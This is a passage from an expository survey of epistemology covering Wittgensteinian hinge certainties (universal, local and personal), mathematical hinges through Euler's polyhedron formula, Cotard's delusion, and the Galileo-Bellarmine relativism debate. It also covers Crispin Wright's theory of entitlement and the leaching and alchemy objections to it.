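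They also describe a hypothesis that avoids the charge of instability. On this hypothesis, a fluctuation produced the world in the year 1000, complete with ruins, manuscripts and fossils, and Julius Caesar never existed. The second law has held since that year, so the records of every physics experiment are reliable, including those that support the laws behind the hypothesis.

Carroll's argument is seriously limited. At most, it supports belief in the part of the past that a theory needs for its own evidence, and a few centuries would be enough for modern physics. It doesn't count against Russell's hypothesis at all, because nobody believes that hypothesis on the basis of records.

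### Entitlement of substance

Wright suggests another way to defend our trust in the past. He has argued that we have a right to trust that nature is regular because we can't make decisions otherwise. We learn about regularities from past cases, so this right should extend to the past. He doubts that it extends to matter or other minds, because someone could apparently make rational decisions without thinking of the world as made of matter or believing that anyone else has a mind.

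A recent idealist theory shows how this might work for matter. In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), a realist and an idealist set out their disagreement together. On the idealist theory, only abstract patterns exist fundamentally, and at each moment you are one of them, not contained in any brain or world. Which pattern you become next is a matter of chance, with the probabilities that an ideal method of induction would assign. In a simplified version, each pattern is a string of 0s and 1s, and the more probable next digit is the one that makes the resulting string easier to compress into a short computer program. The theory predicts that your experience will usually continue as if you lived in a physical world with simple laws. Someone who accepted it could still use induction to decide whether to take the bus.

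The realist raises objections to the theory, and McQueen and Müller leave readers to judge whether the idealist answers them. But the theory only has to be coherent to show that a person can rely on induction without believing that matter is fundamental.

Wright therefore sketches a further kind of warrant without evidence, which he calls entitlement of substance. The idea comes from Kant by way of P. F. Strawson and Gareth Evans. To think of my experience as showing me an objective world, I have to think that things can exist while I am not perceiving them. I then need some idea of why I don't perceive them, such as that they are somewhere else. And to think of something as somewhere else, I need some idea of what sort of thing it is. So if I can't avoid thinking of my experience as showing me an objective world, I am entitled to some basic conception of what that world contains, as long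 as the conception is coherent.

Wright calls the argument promissory. Even if it works, it shows only that I may believe in matter and space, not that I must, since some other conception might do just as well. It also doesn't cover other minds.

His main worry is that it would let someone claim the same entitlement to wood spirits, ectoplasm or gods. A believer could use the three-step pattern too, reasoning that the trees are groaning, so a spirit is angry, so there are wood spirits. If she says that spirits make the trees groan, we can test for another cause, such as the wind, by seeing whether the groaning stops when the wind drops. But she may reply that spirits express their anger through the wind, just as people express anger by shouting, even though we can trace the shout to nerves and muscles.

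We could object that she is adding something to the world that isn't needed to explain the noise. Someone who believed that only her own mind existed could make the same objection to our belief in other people.

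## Universal, local and personal certainties

Some certainties belong to nearly everybody. Others are local, and some communities have been as certain of wood spirits as their neighbours were of trees. Still others are about one person's own life, like Wittgenstein's certainty that he was called L.W. Who holds a certainty affects how easily its holders can lose it and what happens when they meet people who don't share it.

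Moyal-Sharrock (2003), in *Logic in Action*, went through the hinges that Wittgenstein mentions in *On Certainty* and sorted them into four classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Wittgenstein's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | People who share a language or a way of counting | 2 + 2 = 4; what the colour of human blood is called |
| Personal | One person | I come from such and such a city; I have never been on the moon; I have just had lunch |
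| Local | A community at a particular time | Nobody can get to the moon; the earth is round; a railway station is where trains usually arrive |
| Universal | All normal human beings from an early age | I have a body; there are physical objects; trees do not gradually change into men |

She thinks all of these work as rules of grammar, not as beliefs, using "grammar" broadly for whatever must be in place for us to make sense. People acquire them in different ways. A one-year-old who can't yet speak shows by using her body that she is certain she has one, and nobody taught her this. Other hinges come from training. At §476 Wittgenstein remarks that children do not learn that books and armchairs exist, but learn to fetch books and sit in armchairs.

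People can lose many personal hinges and still reason well. At §159 Wittgenstein mentions his belief that the people who passed for his parents really were his parents. Some people now learn from a commercial DNA test that the man who raised them is not their biological father. They may wonder what else their family has hidden, but they can still read the report, question their mother and order a second test.

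Other people can often check our personal hinges too. In *The Animal in Epistemology*, Moyal-Sharrock (2016) uses her own certainty that she speaks French as an example. Someone who heard her might suspect that she was only imitating a French speaker, and could find out by talking to her.

Her strongest claim is that anyone whose thoughts or actions showed that a universal hinge did not stand fast for them would have lost their grip on sense. If she is right, nobody could give up a universal hinge and go on inquiring.

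### Brains and the bounds of sense

Michael Williams argued that hinges can't be the foundations of knowledge, because foundations would have to be the same for everyone and hinges vary between cultures. Moyal-Sharrock (2013) replied in *On Coliva's Judgmental Hinges* that some hinges are universal, such as "I have a brain".

Fortney (2019), in *Universal Hinges and the Bounds of Sense*, objects that people must have been investigating things and discussing what they found before anyone could discover brains. If nobody could make sense without being certain of having a brain, those people were not making sense, and neither is a child today who hasn't heard of brains. Moyal-Sharrock relies on Wittgenstein's remark at §159 that as children we learn facts, such as that every human being has a brain, and take them on trust. Fortney thinks "we" here means Wittgenstein's contemporaries. The passage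 at §4 about surgeons finding an empty skull supports him, since we can easily follow the story.

Fortney has similar doubts about other entries on her lists. Someone who believes that people can recover from being beheaded is wrong but still makes sense. People who had never seen a bird would have no view on whether humans can turn into birds. Even if every culture shares some certainty, that may only be because they have all encountered the same things.

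Moyal-Sharrock could reply that people can be certain of something without having words for it, as the one-year-old is certain of her body. But the child shows her certainty whenever she reaches for a toy, and it is hard to think of anything people ignorant of anatomy do that would show certainty about what is inside their skulls.

Fortney proposes working out what makes a hinge universal before listing the universal hinges. He suggests that they are the certainties a creature needs to take part in language at roughly the level of ordinary human conversation. They include the certainties that there is a world and that other people exist, because nobody learns to talk without handling things and dealing with other speakers. Certainties about brains or birds are not universal in this sense. Fortney accepts that intelligent Martians with their own languages would also be within the bounds of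 sense.

Fortney's test improves on an unexplained list, but it is harder to apply than he suggests. Learning to talk may require that other people exist, but it doesn't obviously require the learner to be *certain* that they do. It also requires a brain, and a learner needn't be certain that she has one. Fortney answers that competent speakers show by how they live that the world and other people stand fast for them, and that a philosopher who claims to doubt the external world is misdescribing herself. This is convincing about other people, whom a speaker questions, obeys and tries to please. It is less convincing about matter, because an idealist could say that catching a bus is as consistent with her theory as with anyone else's.

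### The moon and the riverbed

Wittgenstein, who died eighteen years before the first people walked on the moon, was certain that nobody had ever been there. At §108 he says that our whole system of physics forbids us to believe otherwise, because anyone who claimed to have been there would have to explain how he overcame gravity and lived without an atmosphere. At §286 he considers people who believe that such journeys sometimes happen, and says that they are wrong and we know it, and that their system of knowledge is "evidently the poorer one by far".

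Wittgenstein compares changes of this kind to changes in a river. At §96 he imagines that some propositions have hardened and serve as channels for others that are still fluid, and that in time the hard ones may become fluid and the fluid ones harden. He distinguishes the movement of the water from a shift of the riverbed, but says there is no sharp division between them. At §99 he adds that the bank is partly hard rock, which changes imperceptibly or not at all, and partly sand, which the river washes away in one place and deposits in another.

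In 1950 people took it for granted that nobody had been on the moon. If a man had said he spent last night there, few people would have looked into his story. They would have used what they knew about the moon to judge the man, and concluded that he was joking or ill. During the 1960s, as engineers prepared for a landing, people began to think the claim that nobody had been on the moon might soon be false, and in July 1969 they could check it by watching the landing on television.

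By then the sentence was an ordinary empirical claim. Coliva (2025) argues in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge* that its negation has since become a hinge. When someone denies the moon landings, most of us try to explain the denial rather than reopen the question. The earth's movement around the sun, another of her examples, became a hinge in the same way. Astronomers needed a great deal of evidence to establish it, but they no longer test it and would dismiss an observation that seemed to contradict it.

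The engineers who sent people to the moon relied on the physics that Wittgenstein thought ruled out the journey. He had asked how anyone could overcome gravity and live without air, and the answers were a large enough rocket and a supply of oxygen. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, and a rocket engineer could have told Wittgenstein at the time that he was mistaken about what physics implied. The hinge had always been open to investigation, and people gave it up by relying on other certainties, most of which did not change.

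Moyal-Sharrock holds that a hinge is neither true nor false, so it cannot turn out to be false. The same words can also be used to state a fact, which is true or false, and she calls this the hinge's doppelgänger. Her view describes well how people's use of the sentence "Nobody has been on the moon" changed. But people in 1950 surely also thought the sentence was *true*, and a secret flight to the moon the year before would have made them wrong.

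Philosophers also disagree about the rock. Moyal-Sharrock reads §99 as saying that some hinges never change, and Fortney reports that she identifies these with the universal ones. Coliva distinguishes de facto hinges, like the one about the moon, from de jure hinges, such as "there are physical objects". She thinks nobody can revise a de jure hinge, because the practice of gathering evidence about objects depends on it. Wittgenstein writes that the rock changes imperceptibly or not at all, which doesn't commit him to any particular hinge being permanent.

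### Euler's formula

Philosophers disagree about whether mathematics has hinges, though it seems the most likely place to find ones that never change. Coliva argues that 12 × 12 = 144 is not a hinge, because people can justify it and further mathematical activities do not presuppose it. If mathematics has any hinges, she thinks, they are its axioms. Other philosophers accept that there are mathematical hinges but disagree about whether anything justifies them.

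Fairhurst, Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Against a global conception of mathematical hinges*, reject an assumption they find in most of these accounts, that a mathematical hinge has the same status in every context. Their main example comes from Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*. The mathematician Leonhard Euler noticed that a polyhedron's (a solid with flat faces) number of corners plus its number of faces minus its number of edges equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 6 faces and 12 edges, and 8 + 6 − 12 = 2.

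Now take two tetrahedra, which are pyramids with four triangular faces, and join them at a single corner. The resulting figure has 7 corners, 8 faces and 12 edges, so the formula gives 3. A mathematician could respond in several ways:

- She could give up the formula, which she would then be treating as an ordinary claim that a counterexample has refuted.
- She could say that the figure is not a polyhedron. The formula would then be part of her definition of "polyhedron", and no figure could count against it.
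- She could say that the point where the tetrahedra meet is a joint and not a corner. That leaves 6 corners, and 6 + 8 − 12 = 2. The formula would then be telling her how to count.

Fairhurst and colleagues think the formula is a different kind of hinge in each of the last two cases. It needs no justification as a definition, but it has some as a guide to counting, because people who count that way keep getting the same total.

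Lakatos's dialogue also shows how two hinges can conflict. The first counterexample to the formula is a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, which gives 4 instead of 2. Some students have been assuming that any solid whose surface consists of polygons is a polyhedron. Nobody states this assumption until the hollow cube appears, and then it conflicts with the formula. For a while the class can take neither for granted and has to decide which to keep.

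Fairhurst and colleagues say that Euler felt no need to prove the formula, but he published an attempted proof in 1758. This mistake doesn't affect their main point, since anyone who comes across the joined tetrahedra can respond in any of the three ways. The point is much harder to extend to simple arithmetic. If a tray with twelve rows of twelve eggs turns out to hold 143, we conclude that an egg is missing or that we miscounted. To show that 12 × 12 = 144 can become fluid too, they would need a case in which it was reasonable to blame the multiplication.

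### Patients who say they are dead

In 1880 the French neurologist Jules Cotard described a woman who said she had no brain, nerves, chest or stomach, and did not need to eat. Psychiatrists now use the name Cotard's syndrome for delusions in which patients deny that parts of their bodies exist or insist that they are dead. Young and Leafhead (1996), in *Betwixt Life and Death*, describe a patient they call JK, who said she was dead. She agreed that she could feel her heart beating. When her interviewer suggested this was evidence that she was alive, she replied that it could not be, since she had such feelings even though she was dead.

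Moyal-Sharrock would not call JK mistaken. Wittgenstein says at §155 that if Moore denied the things he declares certain, we should regard him as demented, and Moyal-Sharrock comments that when someone denies a hinge, we question either their English or their sanity. That seems right about JK. But Wittgenstein says at §494 that he cannot doubt a certain proposition "without giving up all judgment", and JK had not done so, since she understood the question and reported her heartbeat correctly. Her reply is even logically sound, because if a dead woman's heart can beat, a beating heart doesn't prove that its owner is alive.

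The philosopher John Campbell suggested in *Rationality, Meaning, and the Analysis of Delusion* (2001) that a delusion may play the same role for a patient as a hinge does for other people. JK's reply fits this well. She held fixed the claim that she was dead and changed her view of what a heartbeat shows, rather than weighing her heartbeat against the claim. Similarly, we hold the multiplication fixed and conclude that an egg is missing.

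Young and Leafhead see the delusion as an attempt to explain a strange experience. Patients often feel that nothing moves them any more, and someone who is severely depressed may look for the cause in herself and conclude that she has died. On this account, she has lost the certainty that she is alive, but "I am dead" isn't a hinge, because she has some evidence for it, though very poor evidence.

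A defender of universal hinges could deny even that. Wittgenstein says at §255 that a man who keeps inspecting his hands to make sure they exist may only be doing something *like* doubting. Perhaps JK only says that she is dead, while everything else she does shows her certainty that she is alive. This is plausible if a patient announces that she is dead and then asks what is for lunch, but much less so if she stops eating on the grounds that the dead need no food, as some patients do.

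Unless we accept this last reading in every case, illness can take away a universal certainty without destroying a person's ability to reason. The damage seems greatest in inquiries that depend on the lost certainty. JK could no longer use her own heartbeat to find out whether she was alive, but her delusion need not have stopped her from finding out the time.

### When groups hold different hinges

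A delusion usually sets a patient apart from everyone around her. When a whole community lives by a different hinge, it is harder to call them ill, and they may say the same of us. Epistemic relativists think that there is sometimes no rational way to settle such a disagreement. Piedrahita, in *Can Hinge Epistemology Close the Door on Epistemic Relativism?*, divides their position into four claims:

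1. Whether a belief is justified depends on a particular system of norms and assumptions.
2. People have radically different systems.
3. No neutral, rational method exists for justifying one system over another.
4. All systems are equally valid.

Kusch, in *Relativism in the Philosophy of Science*, adds that a change of system may feel like a conversion, because neither the evidence nor the person's earlier beliefs settle the matter. Wittgenstein similarly writes at §612 that "At the end of reasons comes persuasion," and gives the example of missionaries converting people. Hinge epistemology can seem to lead to relativism, since many versions hold that justification depends on hinges and that nobody can justify the hinges. Carter, in *Epistemic Pluralism, Epistemic Relativism and ‘Hinge’ Epistemology*, thinks that hinge epistemologists are at least arguably committed to saying that no facts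 make one system more correct than another.

Philosophers often discuss relativism using the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine about whether the earth moves. Galileo relied on observation, and Bellarmine relied on both observation and what the Bible seemed to say about the heavens. According to relativists, neither could defend his method to the other without using that same method.

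In earlier work, Coliva replied that Bellarmine and Galileo were not using radically different systems. Bellarmine had to use his eyes to read the Bible, and he needed the same logic as Galileo to draw conclusions from it. Piedrahita thinks a relativist can resist this argument, because Bellarmine needed his eyes to find out what the Bible said, but they were not his reason for believing it.

Pritchard instead looks for common ground in the über hinge, the general commitment that we are not radically and fundamentally mistaken in our beliefs. He thinks all our particular hinges express this commitment. People who disagree can use their shared beliefs to change each other's minds about other things, and their particular hinges may change over time as a result. Piedrahita objects that the über hinge is too general to favour either side. Bellarmine could accept it and still say that nobody had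 given him a neutral reason to think he was the one deceived.

*Universal* hinges have the same weakness. Moyal-Sharrock's *Fighting Relativism* defends Wittgenstein against the charge of relativism, and Fortney reports that it does so by treating the universal hinges as a standard that all cultures share. Everyone is more likely to share the hinges on Fortney's shorter list. But people who agree that there is a world with other people in it can still disagree about whether the earth moves.

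Piedrahita's own solution is to use the über hinge as a test for choosing between hinges. If accepting one hinge could lead me to think that I am radically and systematically deceived, and I could accept another that would not, I should accept the second. Piedrahita argues that if Bellarmine had kept putting the Bible first, he would have had to conclude that much of what people had learned from observation, geometry and optics was wrong. If Galileo was wrong about the Bible, only his religious beliefs were threatened, and he could continue the rest of his inquiries. Either man could have made this comparison, and Piedrahita thinks it favours Galileo.

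The test is sensible, but it isn't as neutral as he needs it to be. Bellarmine could have said that being wrong about what God has revealed is as radical a mistake as anyone can make. Anyone who treats it as a limited error about religion has already sided with Galileo.

The test also probably would not have settled the dispute at the time. Piedrahita acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated that the earth moves. Galileo's contemporaries also had Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary earth. It fitted the observations as well as Copernicus's system did, so Bellarmine could have adopted it without rejecting any geometry or optics. Astronomers had no direct evidence of the earth's motion until the 1720s, when James Bradley detected its effect on the apparent positions of stars.

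Bellarmine's words suggest that such evidence could have moved him. In a letter of April 1615, which Piedrahita quotes, he wrote that if there were a true demonstration that the earth circles the sun, one would have to take great care in explaining the passages of Scripture that seem to say otherwise. He thought it better to say "we do not understand them" than to call something false that had been demonstrated. He would then have changed his mind about what Scripture meant, and the two men could have agreed about the earth, although a relativist can point out that he would still have been certain that Scripture was true.

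Other disagreements are harder to resolve. Coliva's example is "God exists", which she calls a nurtured hinge because people typically acquire it from the culture they grow up in. A believer who cites the Bible as the word of God and an atheist who accepts only scientific explanations each rely on something the other rejects. She thinks that more evidence of either kind would not help, and that relativism holds in such cases. She sees no comparable problem with people who believe the earth is flat, because the evidence against them is overwhelming and they could come to appreciate it.

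Even when neither side can persuade the other, their systems may not be equally valid, because one may lead people to the truth much more often. A person who reasons with "tonk" can defend its rules by using them, and we may have no argument that she would accept, but her rules still lead from truths to falsehoods.

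## Entitlement: a right to trust without evidence

Galileo and Bellarmine disagreed about whether the earth moves, but both trusted their eyes, memories and reasoning. Neither had an independent check on all of these together, and nobody has found one since. If we need warrant for such trust, it is hard to see where we could get it, and the simplest answer is that we don't need any.

Wright distinguishes liberal from conservative views of warrant. Suppose a wall looks red to me and I have no reason to think that anything is wrong with my eyes. A liberal thinks this is enough to warrant my believing that the wall is red. A conservative thinks I also need warrant for accepting that my eyes are working, which I can't get from the look of the wall. Pryor's dogmatism is a liberal view of perception, while Wright's own view is conservative.

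Nobody could sensibly be a liberal about everything, because that would permit endless carelessness, or a conservative about everything, because that would make warrant almost impossible to get. A judge might trust her own eyes without prior warrant but want some reason to think a witness is honest before believing him.

Whether I need independent reason to accept a presupposition may also depend on my surroundings. Martin Davies, in his half of Wright and Davies, develops an old example of Wright's in which I see Jones mark an X on what looks like a ballot paper. In a country that holds election drills as often as we hold fire drills, I can't tell from this whether Jones has voted, and I need some other reason to think that the election is real. In a country where nobody has heard of election drills, and where I may not even have the concept of one, it is much less plausible that I need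 a reason to rule one out.

Davies uses the example to question a step in the sceptic's argument. If I had good reason to *doubt* that the election was real, the X on the paper would no longer give me warrant for thinking that Jones had voted. The sceptic concludes that I need good reason to *accept* that the election is real. Wright grants this step and tries to supply the missing warrant, but Pryor denies that the conclusion follows. Davies describes a weaker right, which he calls negative entitlement, that suits Pryor's view. We have a right not to bother about a presupposition until something gives us reason to, even if we have never thought about it.

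### Seeing and claiming to see

Wright thinks liberals and conservatives are each partly right. Small children are the best evidence for liberalism. A child who sees a dog surely has warrant for believing there is a dog, though she has never thought about tricks of the light and doesn't know what a visual system is.

Conservatism is more convincing when somebody makes a claim. Suppose I look out of the window and say that a blue jay has landed on the bird feeder. A friend asks whether I think my eyes are working today. I can't very well answer that I have no view and don't need one. I have to say "Of course" or take back my claim.

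Wright tries to do justice to both by arguing that we need warrant for presuppositions but don't have to earn it. He calls this unearned warrant entitlement and compares it to a moral right. A person can have a right without knowing it, and what she does within her rights is legitimate even if she couldn't defend it. If we all have a right to trust our senses until we find evidence against them, the child is within her rights when she believes that there is a dog, and so am I when I say "Of course". Nobody has to do anything to qualify, which is why Wright gave his 2014 paper the subtitle "Welfare State Epistemology".

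This version of conservatism requires no more of the child than liberalism does. Wright says that the child need not trust her eyesight in any sense that involves thinking about it, and that such trust becomes a commitment only when people reflect on what they claim to know. He thereby concedes most of what liberals say about children.

Davies concedes that once somebody asks whether my eyes are working, I should presumably take some attitude like belief or trust, and not merely refrain from doubting. He and Wright still disagree about which warrant comes first. For a dogmatist, what I see can give me my first warrant for thinking that my senses are reliable, but Wright thinks I need warrant for trusting them beforehand.

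### The two conditions

Wright described four kinds of entitlement in 2004. One appeals to Reichenbach's argument about induction, another to the needs of people making decisions, and a third to our need for some conception of what the world contains. The fourth, "entitlement of cognitive project", concerns the presuppositions of particular inquiries.

Entitlement is Wright's answer to the problem of the books, which he counted without first checking his eyes or his memory. If he ought to have checked his eyes and memory, even with no particular worry about them, then he also ought to have checked whatever those checks presupposed, and so on. He would never have reason to stop unless he could expect to arrive at presuppositions safer than the ones he started with.

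Wright concludes that having warrant can't require all this checking, whereas a sceptic would conclude that the total was unwarranted. Wright thinks every inquiry involves some risk, much as riding a bicycle means relying on the steering and the road surface. On his view, we need earned warrant only for the presuppositions that we have some specific reason to worry about.

He proposes that we are entitled to a presupposition of an inquiry if it meets two conditions:

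1. We have no sufficient reason to believe that it is untrue.
2. Any attempt to justify it would involve further presuppositions that were no more secure, and so on without end.

The inquiry must also be worth attempting, meaning that success would leave us better off than not trying, and failure would leave us no worse off.

The second condition describes a regress of checks, so we have this kind of entitlement only when no independent check is available. A carpenter who can check her tape against a certified steel bar has no such entitlement to trust the tape, because the bar is more secure than the tape. If she is right to trust the tape unchecked, she must have evidence for it, such as the maker's reputation or the years she has used it to make doors that fitted.

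### Dreams, dice and other possible worlds

"I am not dreaming" seems to meet both conditions. Every inquiry that relies on perception presupposes it, and I have no reason to think it is false. Any investigation of it would presuppose it again. The sceptic used this last fact to argue that I have no warrant for thinking I am awake, whereas Wright uses it to explain why I don't need evidence that I am.

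Wright intends entitlements to be rights we can discover by reflection, whatever situation we are in. So a person who is dreaming, and has no reason to suspect it, is as entitled as anyone else to trust that she is awake, even though she is wrong. A patient with Anton syndrome is blind but believes he can see. Once he has heard the doctor's verdict, he is not entitled to trust his sight, because he has reason to believe he is blind and so fails the first condition.

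A theory that grants warrant without evidence could easily grant it to too many assumptions. Wright tests his theory on someone who rolls a pair of dice for each horse to predict the winners of tomorrow's races at Newmarket, and who presupposes that this method works. He fails the first condition for entitlement, since there is every reason to think that the method doesn't work, but Wright considers his failure to meet the second more fundamental. He fails the second because anyone can check the method by comparing its predictions with the results. That comparison discredits the dice only because watching a race is a more secure way of finding out who won. If it were no more secure than rolling dice, we would have a stalemate and should suspend judgement.

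Wright's next example is harder because nobody can make such a comparison. The American philosopher David Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real as ours but are not connected to it in space or time. Suppose someone claims to have a faculty of intuition through which she learns about these worlds. We have no evidence that her intuitions are unreliable as long as they are consistent, and she could check them only by consulting the same faculty again, so she seems to meet both conditions.

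Wright replies that we may well be entitled to trust our intuitions about what is possible, but not to accept Lewis's theory of what makes those intuitions true. This kind of entitlement lets us trust that a faculty is working, as long as nobody is questioning what the faculty is about.

This excludes Lewis's worlds, but the proviso makes the theory less useful than it first appears. A medium who already takes for granted that there are spirits, and who reports only what nobody else could check, still seems entitled to trust her ability to hear them.

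The proviso also explains why this entitlement does not cover our beliefs in a material world, other minds and the past. These beliefs fail the second condition because nobody knows how to begin checking them, so an endless series of checks cannot start.

Wright excuses me from checking my eyes because the series of checks would be endless. He can't also excuse our beliefs about what exists on the ground that they can't be checked at all, though that may look like a better excuse, because he would then have to excuse belief in Lewis's worlds, which nobody knows how to begin checking either. He therefore needs a separate defence of our beliefs about what exists, and he offers the entitlement of substance, which he only sketches.

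### Why the attitude has to be trust

Wright is willing to grant that nobody can rationally *believe* a proposition without evidence. He therefore describes entitlement as a right to accept a proposition, where acceptance includes attitudes other than belief. For example, a cautious driver may act on the assumption that every other motorist is dangerously foolish, and a court must presume a defendant innocent until proven guilty.

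Acting on an assumption can be rational without any evidence for it. Wright imagines Robinson Crusoe starving on an island where the only possible food is brightly coloured fruit of kinds he has never seen. Crusoe has no reason to think the fruit is edible, but he will die if he doesn't eat, so he should eat it. He can do so however pessimistic he is about his chances.

An inquirer needs more than Crusoe's attitude. Suppose I want to measure a table, but someone has cast doubt on my only tape, and I now have no view about whether it is accurate. I could reason, as Crusoe does, that I should use the tape because it's all I have. If it reads 1.75 metres, I may adopt that as a working figure. But I can't rationally *believe* that the table is 1.75 metres long while I'm undecided about whether the tape is accurate. Nor can I look out of the window and rationally believe that it is snowing while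 I'm undecided about whether my eyes are reliable.

To support ordinary beliefs, entitlement has to be a right to trust. Trusting a proposition excludes doubting it but doesn't require evidence for it. In 2004 Wright thought Reichenbach's defence of induction had a weakness because it seemed to justify only acting as if nature were uniform, not trusting that it is. By 2014 he had decided that the same reasoning could justify trust, if we compare the results of trusting induction with those of not trusting it.

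People can't decide to trust something, any more than they can decide to believe it. Wright argues that this doesn't matter, because we already trust induction and are only asking whether that trust is rational. On his view, if someone who could choose her attitudes would be rational to choose this one, it is rational for us to have it.

### Is the warrant merely practical?

Wright's defence of trust sounds more like advice about what to do than a reason to think anything is true. Pritchard complained in 2007 that it was "merely a pragmatic resolution" of the sceptical problem. We may be unable to inquire without accepting certain things, but that doesn't make them any more likely to be true.

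Carrie Jenkins developed the complaint in detail in *Entitlement and rationality* (2007), which distinguishes practical rationality from epistemic rationality, the kind that concerns knowledge and truth. If somebody will give you chocolate for accepting a proposition, you have a practical reason to accept it but not an epistemic one. As far as we can tell, trusting our senses is practical, and the story of the deceiving demon does nothing to show otherwise. The story raises the question of whether trusting them is epistemically rational, and Jenkins thinks Wright has to answer it.

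She suggests he might reply that we can't help trusting our senses and that nobody is to blame for what they can't help. But we only have to trust them if we want to pursue certain inquiries. Someone who had to kill a man to get a job is still to blame, because he could have gone without the job.

Wright might instead appeal to the kind of benefit that trust offers. Pascal argued that we should believe in God because we stand to gain eternal happiness and have nothing to lose. Wright can say that trusting our senses offers us true beliefs, which are the sort of benefit that matters epistemically. Jenkins replies by imagining a "quirky goddess" who will make all the rest of my thinking go splendidly if I believe a certain falsehood for which I have no evidence. I would gain many true beliefs, but my belief in the falsehood would still be epistemically irrational.

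Jenkins compares this with doing a crossword. Suppose a goddess will help me with all the other clues if I write in a word that I have no reason to think is right. If I write it in, I still haven't solved that clue well. Similarly, she argues, when we ask whether accepting a proposition is rational, we should consider only the aim of accepting that proposition, which is to accept something that is probably true given our situation. Wright's argument gives us no reason to think the proposition is probably true.

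Wright answered in 2014 that a reason is practical if it moves us only because we have a certain goal, whatever that goal is. Practical reasons are therefore not a separate kind of reason. If believing in God would relieve poverty and disease on a huge scale, that benefit would be both a practical and a moral reason to believe. Likewise, a practical reason can be epistemic if the goal it serves is truth.

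Wright admits that this isn't enough. Goldbach's conjecture, which was unproved when he was writing, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 28 is the sum of 11 and 17. Wright imagines a demon who will teach him powerful methods of discovering mathematical truths if he can bring himself to believe the conjecture without a proof. The belief would lead him to truths, yet there still seems to be something wrong with it. It would be a compromise, like doing something regrettable for the sake of a greater good.

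Wright therefore adds that a real entitlement must promise some epistemic gain, and that trusting without evidence must not breach any proper standard of inquiry. Belief in Goldbach's conjecture presumably fails, because mathematicians can investigate numbers without it, and it is connected with the reward only because the demon chose to connect them. But anyone who thinks that accepting *anything* without evidence breaches a proper standard will say that our trust in our senses fails too.

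### The ideal of accepting nothing without evidence

Wright argues that the rule that we should accept nothing without evidence, which he calls the Evidential Ideal, is incoherent. A footprint is evidence that somebody walked along the beach only for people who already accept a good deal about sand and feet. What I see is evidence about my surroundings only if I accept that experience has something to do with them. Inquirers were never in a position to start from nothing and accept only what they had evidence for. Wright compares regretting this to regretting that not everyone can be at the front of a queue.

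A sceptic could answer that we can live up to the ideal by giving up inquiry altogether. Wright more or less agrees, but he thinks this discredits the ideal. If a moral code required us never to do anything for fear of causing harm, we would conclude that the code needed rewriting.

Jenkins had already questioned whether a standard of rationality has to be achievable. It would be odd to say that Kate is morally obliged to do something she can't do, but not to say that she would have to do it to be epistemically rational. If Jenkins is right, the fact that we can't meet the Evidential Ideal shows only that we all fall short of it. Wright would advise anyone who thinks the ideal is part of our notion of rationality to revise the notion. That may be good advice, but a sceptic who says that we fall short by our present standards could agree with it.

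Michael Williams raised a different difficulty. Wright's argument relies on our valuing truth and inquiry, but only observation can show what people value, and the sceptic has put observation in question. Wright answers that the sceptic relies on the same values, since his arguments disturb only people who care whether their beliefs are true. If I defend an action by showing that the alternative is unjust, you miss the point if you reply that this matters only to people who care about justice.

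Even if we must all accept something without evidence, that doesn't entitle us to accept any particular thing. Jenkins gives the example of a scientist who relies on sensitive instruments for years without testing them. Checking has to stop somewhere, but she has stopped in the wrong place. Under the two conditions she has no entitlement to trust the instruments, because she could find a more secure test. The conditions don't exclude every prejudice, however, and Wright regards distinguishing real entitlements from prejudices as perhaps the greatest challenge his theory still faces.

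### Leaching

Suppose Wright is correct that we are entitled to trust that there is a material world. He calls such a proposition a cornerstone because, without warrant for it, we could not rationally claim warrant for any belief in a whole region of thought. If we hold the cornerstone on trust, it may seem that we must also hold on trust every belief that depends on it. Wright calls this problem leaching and compares it to damp rising through a house from the foundations.

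He takes his sharpest version of the problem from Sebastiano Moruzzi. It consists of three claims that all look true but don't fit together:

- If I run a risk in accepting that there is a material world, I run a risk in accepting that here is a hand.
- I do run a risk in accepting that there is a material world, because I have no evidence for it.
- I know that here is a hand.

The third claim conflicts with the other two if knowing something means being safe from this sort of risk.

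Wright rejects the first claim. If there is a material world and my eyes are working, then I have good evidence that here is a hand, and my belief in the hand is in good order. Trusting these two things without evidence puts at risk only my further belief that my evidence is good, and therefore only my claims about my knowledge. I can know that here is a hand, but I can't know that I know it, and am merely entitled to claim that I do.

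A reliabilist would also say that I know about the hand if my eyes are in fact reliable. Wright adds that I have a right to *claim* to know this, even though I can't show that my eyes are reliable. He thinks such a claim is still worth making when it could be wrong only if something that speaker and listener both rationally trust fails.

Coliva, in *Against (neo-Wittgensteinian) entitlements*, objects to Wright's talk of risk. She argues that people run a risk only when they could have chosen differently, and that we have no rational alternative to relying on our senses. If she is right, Moruzzi's second claim is false and the problem disappears. But people can run a risk even when they have no alternative. An airplane passenger in mid-flight, for example, has to rely on the engines, which can still fail.

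Luca Moretti argued in *Entitlement, epistemic risk and scepticism* (2021) that Wright's replies to Moruzzi don't work. Probability theory helps show why leaching is hard to stop. If there is a hand here, there is a material world, so "here is a hand" can never be more probable than "there is a material world". Suppose that nothing could be evidence for a material world, and that without evidence I should give it a probability of 0.5. Then the probability that there is a hand can't rise above 0.5, however clearly I seem to see one.

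Wright would not accept the figure of 0.5. In an example from 2014, he supposes that an entitlement could support a confidence of 0.95 in a presupposition, which would allow high confidence in ordinary beliefs. But he also says that an entitlement is not based on anything that makes the proposition likely to be true, so he has to explain why it should justify a confidence of 0.95 rather than 0.5. *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching* (Moretti and Wright 2022) restates the problem in terms of probability and offers defenders of entitlement two responses.

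### Alchemy

Davies raised the opposite worry, that evidence for ordinary beliefs might also become evidence for the foundations they rest on. McBride also complains that if I start by trusting that there is a material world, seeing my hand then seems to give me evidence for what I took on trust. Davies calls this alchemy because it would turn "the lead of rational trust into the gold of justified belief".

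In 2004 Wright tried to prevent alchemy by restricting closure. He kept closure for warrant in general, which includes entitlement, but gave it up for evidence, so that I could have evidence that I have a hand but only an entitlement to trust that there is a material world. Davies thought this fit poorly with how we ordinarily reason. If I believe something for good reasons and see that something else follows from it, I normally believe that too, for the same reasons, or I reconsider.

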